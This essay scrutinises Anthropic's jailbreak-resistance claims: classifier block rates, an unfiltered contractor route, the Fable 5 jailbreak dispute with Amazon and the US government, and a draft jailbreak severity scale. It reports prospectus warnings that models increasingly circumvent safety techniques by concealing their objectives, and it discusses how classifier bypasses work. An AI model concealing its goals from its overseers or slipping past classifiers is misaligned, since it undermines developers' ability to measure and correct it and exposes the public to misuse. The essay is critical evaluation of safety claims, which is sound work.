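A spokesperson could truthfully quote any of these as the block rate. The two low rates come from public tests whose designers deliberately left out the most dangerous material. The classifiers should let many of those questions through, so the low rates don't show that the classifiers failed.

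The 99.7% figure looks the most impressive, but the prompts are versions of 25 questions, with about 400 prompts per question on average. If all versions of a question succeeded or failed together, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 11% on the share of such questions that get through. The test also used jailbreaks that were already known.

The best-supported figures come from Anthropic's comparison of an earlier system with the new one on the same saved attacks from a bounty programme. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of the attacks and the new one blocked 98.3%, which is good evidence that the new classifiers are better against those attacks. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deploys are smaller than the ones people had attacked in its public test, and might be less robust than that test implied.

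The report also claims that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which would protect the public even when the classifiers fail. In the public test, graders gave points for specific details, and Anthropic says that an unguarded model's average score was "consistently much higher" than that of the successful jailbreaks. But on one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 compared with 4.4. Averaged over all eight, the jailbroken answers scored about 70% as high as the unguarded ones. Anthropic adds that participants probably moved on to the next question as soon as they had passed. The gap therefore partly reflects when they stopped trying, and an attacker who wanted a better answer would have kept going.

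None of these figures covers traffic that the classifiers don't screen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging for outside contractors' work. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these contractors before April 2026.

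The company later had a model search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

So the gap seems to have done no harm, but it could have mattered more than the measured failure rate. Suppose 1% of harmful requests arrive by a route without filters and the filters block 99.7% of the rest. About 1.3% then get through, more than four times the 0.3% measured in the test. If attackers know about the unfiltered route, they will all use it. A complete claim about a deployed system therefore has to include the share of traffic that the safeguards cover.

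### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Companies have a strong incentive to list risks in a prospectus, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

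*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports several of the company's warnings about its models. The models could develop so quickly that Anthropic can't put adequate safety measures in place. People could misuse them for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and misuse in biology could do even greater harm. The models have also become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

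That last warning is mainly about models that misbehave on their own, but it applies to misuse too. A safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, and Anthropic is telling investors that this may become harder to check.

The prospectus is more pessimistic than the launch announcement, which called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Both can be true, because a safeguard can be good enough today and inadequate for next year's model. A reader should also allow for each document's purpose. An announcement is meant to attract customers, while a list of risk factors is meant to protect the company if something goes wrong and need not include how likely each risk is.

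### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its main claim about jailbreak resistance was that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that an outside partner had sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the compliance rate from this result.

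Within days, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company answered that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. It said that talking the model out of a refusal didn't count, because the classifiers work separately from the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says instead that the restriction against cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Much of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means.

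A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had far greater consequences. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

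On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat.

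Anthropic replied the same day that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Amazon report was consistent with the launch claim, since a system with no known universal jailbreak can still have many narrow ones.

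The government's evidence is not public, and its position is known mostly through unnamed officials. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that can't be bypassed. Many security experts say that no developer can provide such guardrails, so requiring them for release would keep every model off the market. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a more defensible argument, that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. If a model is more dangerous than any other on the market and its developer learns of a bypass, the developer has a reason to restrict the model until someone knows how extensive the bypass is.

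Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so the order is poor evidence of how a neutral regulator would judge the same report. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

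### Whether the jailbreak was narrow

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any of Fable 5's unique abilities.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report added little danger, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. A method that gets a model to find easy flaws in one piece of software might also get it to find hard flaws in another, and rerunning the original examples on weaker models can't rule that out. To test that, someone would have to use the technique on software with vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test.

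Anthropic explained the incident by how it sets its classifiers. The classifiers are meant to stop harmful requests, such as developing malware, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models would miss. As a precaution, they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and says that the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only within it. A reported bypass can therefore be real without being dangerous, and a block rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says how many of the test requests were in the safety margin.

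Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in "over 99% of cases". Anthropic makes clear that this figure applies to one technique, but does not say how many cases it tried or whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Even if the figure is exact, we may learn almost nothing about risk from it. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user gets much the same help. The figure shows that Anthropic repaired a boundary the government cared about, but the repair prevented very little harm if the technique was harmless, as Anthropic claimed. If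 Anthropic was wrong, the important question is what happens with harder vulnerabilities.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its favourable view carries some weight. But the public has only Anthropic's account of this view, without a success rate, a number of hours or a description of the testers' access.

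The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

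After the dispute, Anthropic published its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. A rating combines scores on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gains:

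- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

The other two axes are ease of weaponization and discoverability, which reflect how easy the jailbreak is to use and to obtain. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

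On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would get CJS-0 because other models could do the same things. If the government was right that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, the capability gain would be above zero, and high scores for ease and discoverability would raise the rating. The scale would have narrowed the dispute, without settling it, to one testable question: whether the technique gets anything from Fable 5 that other models can't provide.

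Ratings also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today scores zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which to fix first, but as with uplift, a developer's ratings could improve just because other models had become more dangerous. Under SB 53, information available only from other AI models does not count as already public, so a finding rated CJS-0 could in principle still count towards catastrophic risk.

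Adding up the scores treats the axes as interchangeable. Suppose each runs from zero to four. A jailbreak that gives experts powerful help with many kinds of attack, but takes great skill to use and is private, might score 4, 4, 0 and 0. An easy-to-use public one that gives slight help with a few tasks might score 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both total eight, so they start at the same level, although a state agency would want the first and a casual user the second.

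The scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported. It doesn't measure how many others exist, how long it would take to find one, how many people would use it or how soon the developer would catch them. A claim that a model has no known critical jailbreak therefore depends on who searched and for how long, just as a record of clean testing hours does. It also depends on who rates the jailbreaks, and at present that can be the company that made the model.

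Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately "upon confirmation of severity". The time the company takes to confirm the rating adds to the delay before those fixes begin.
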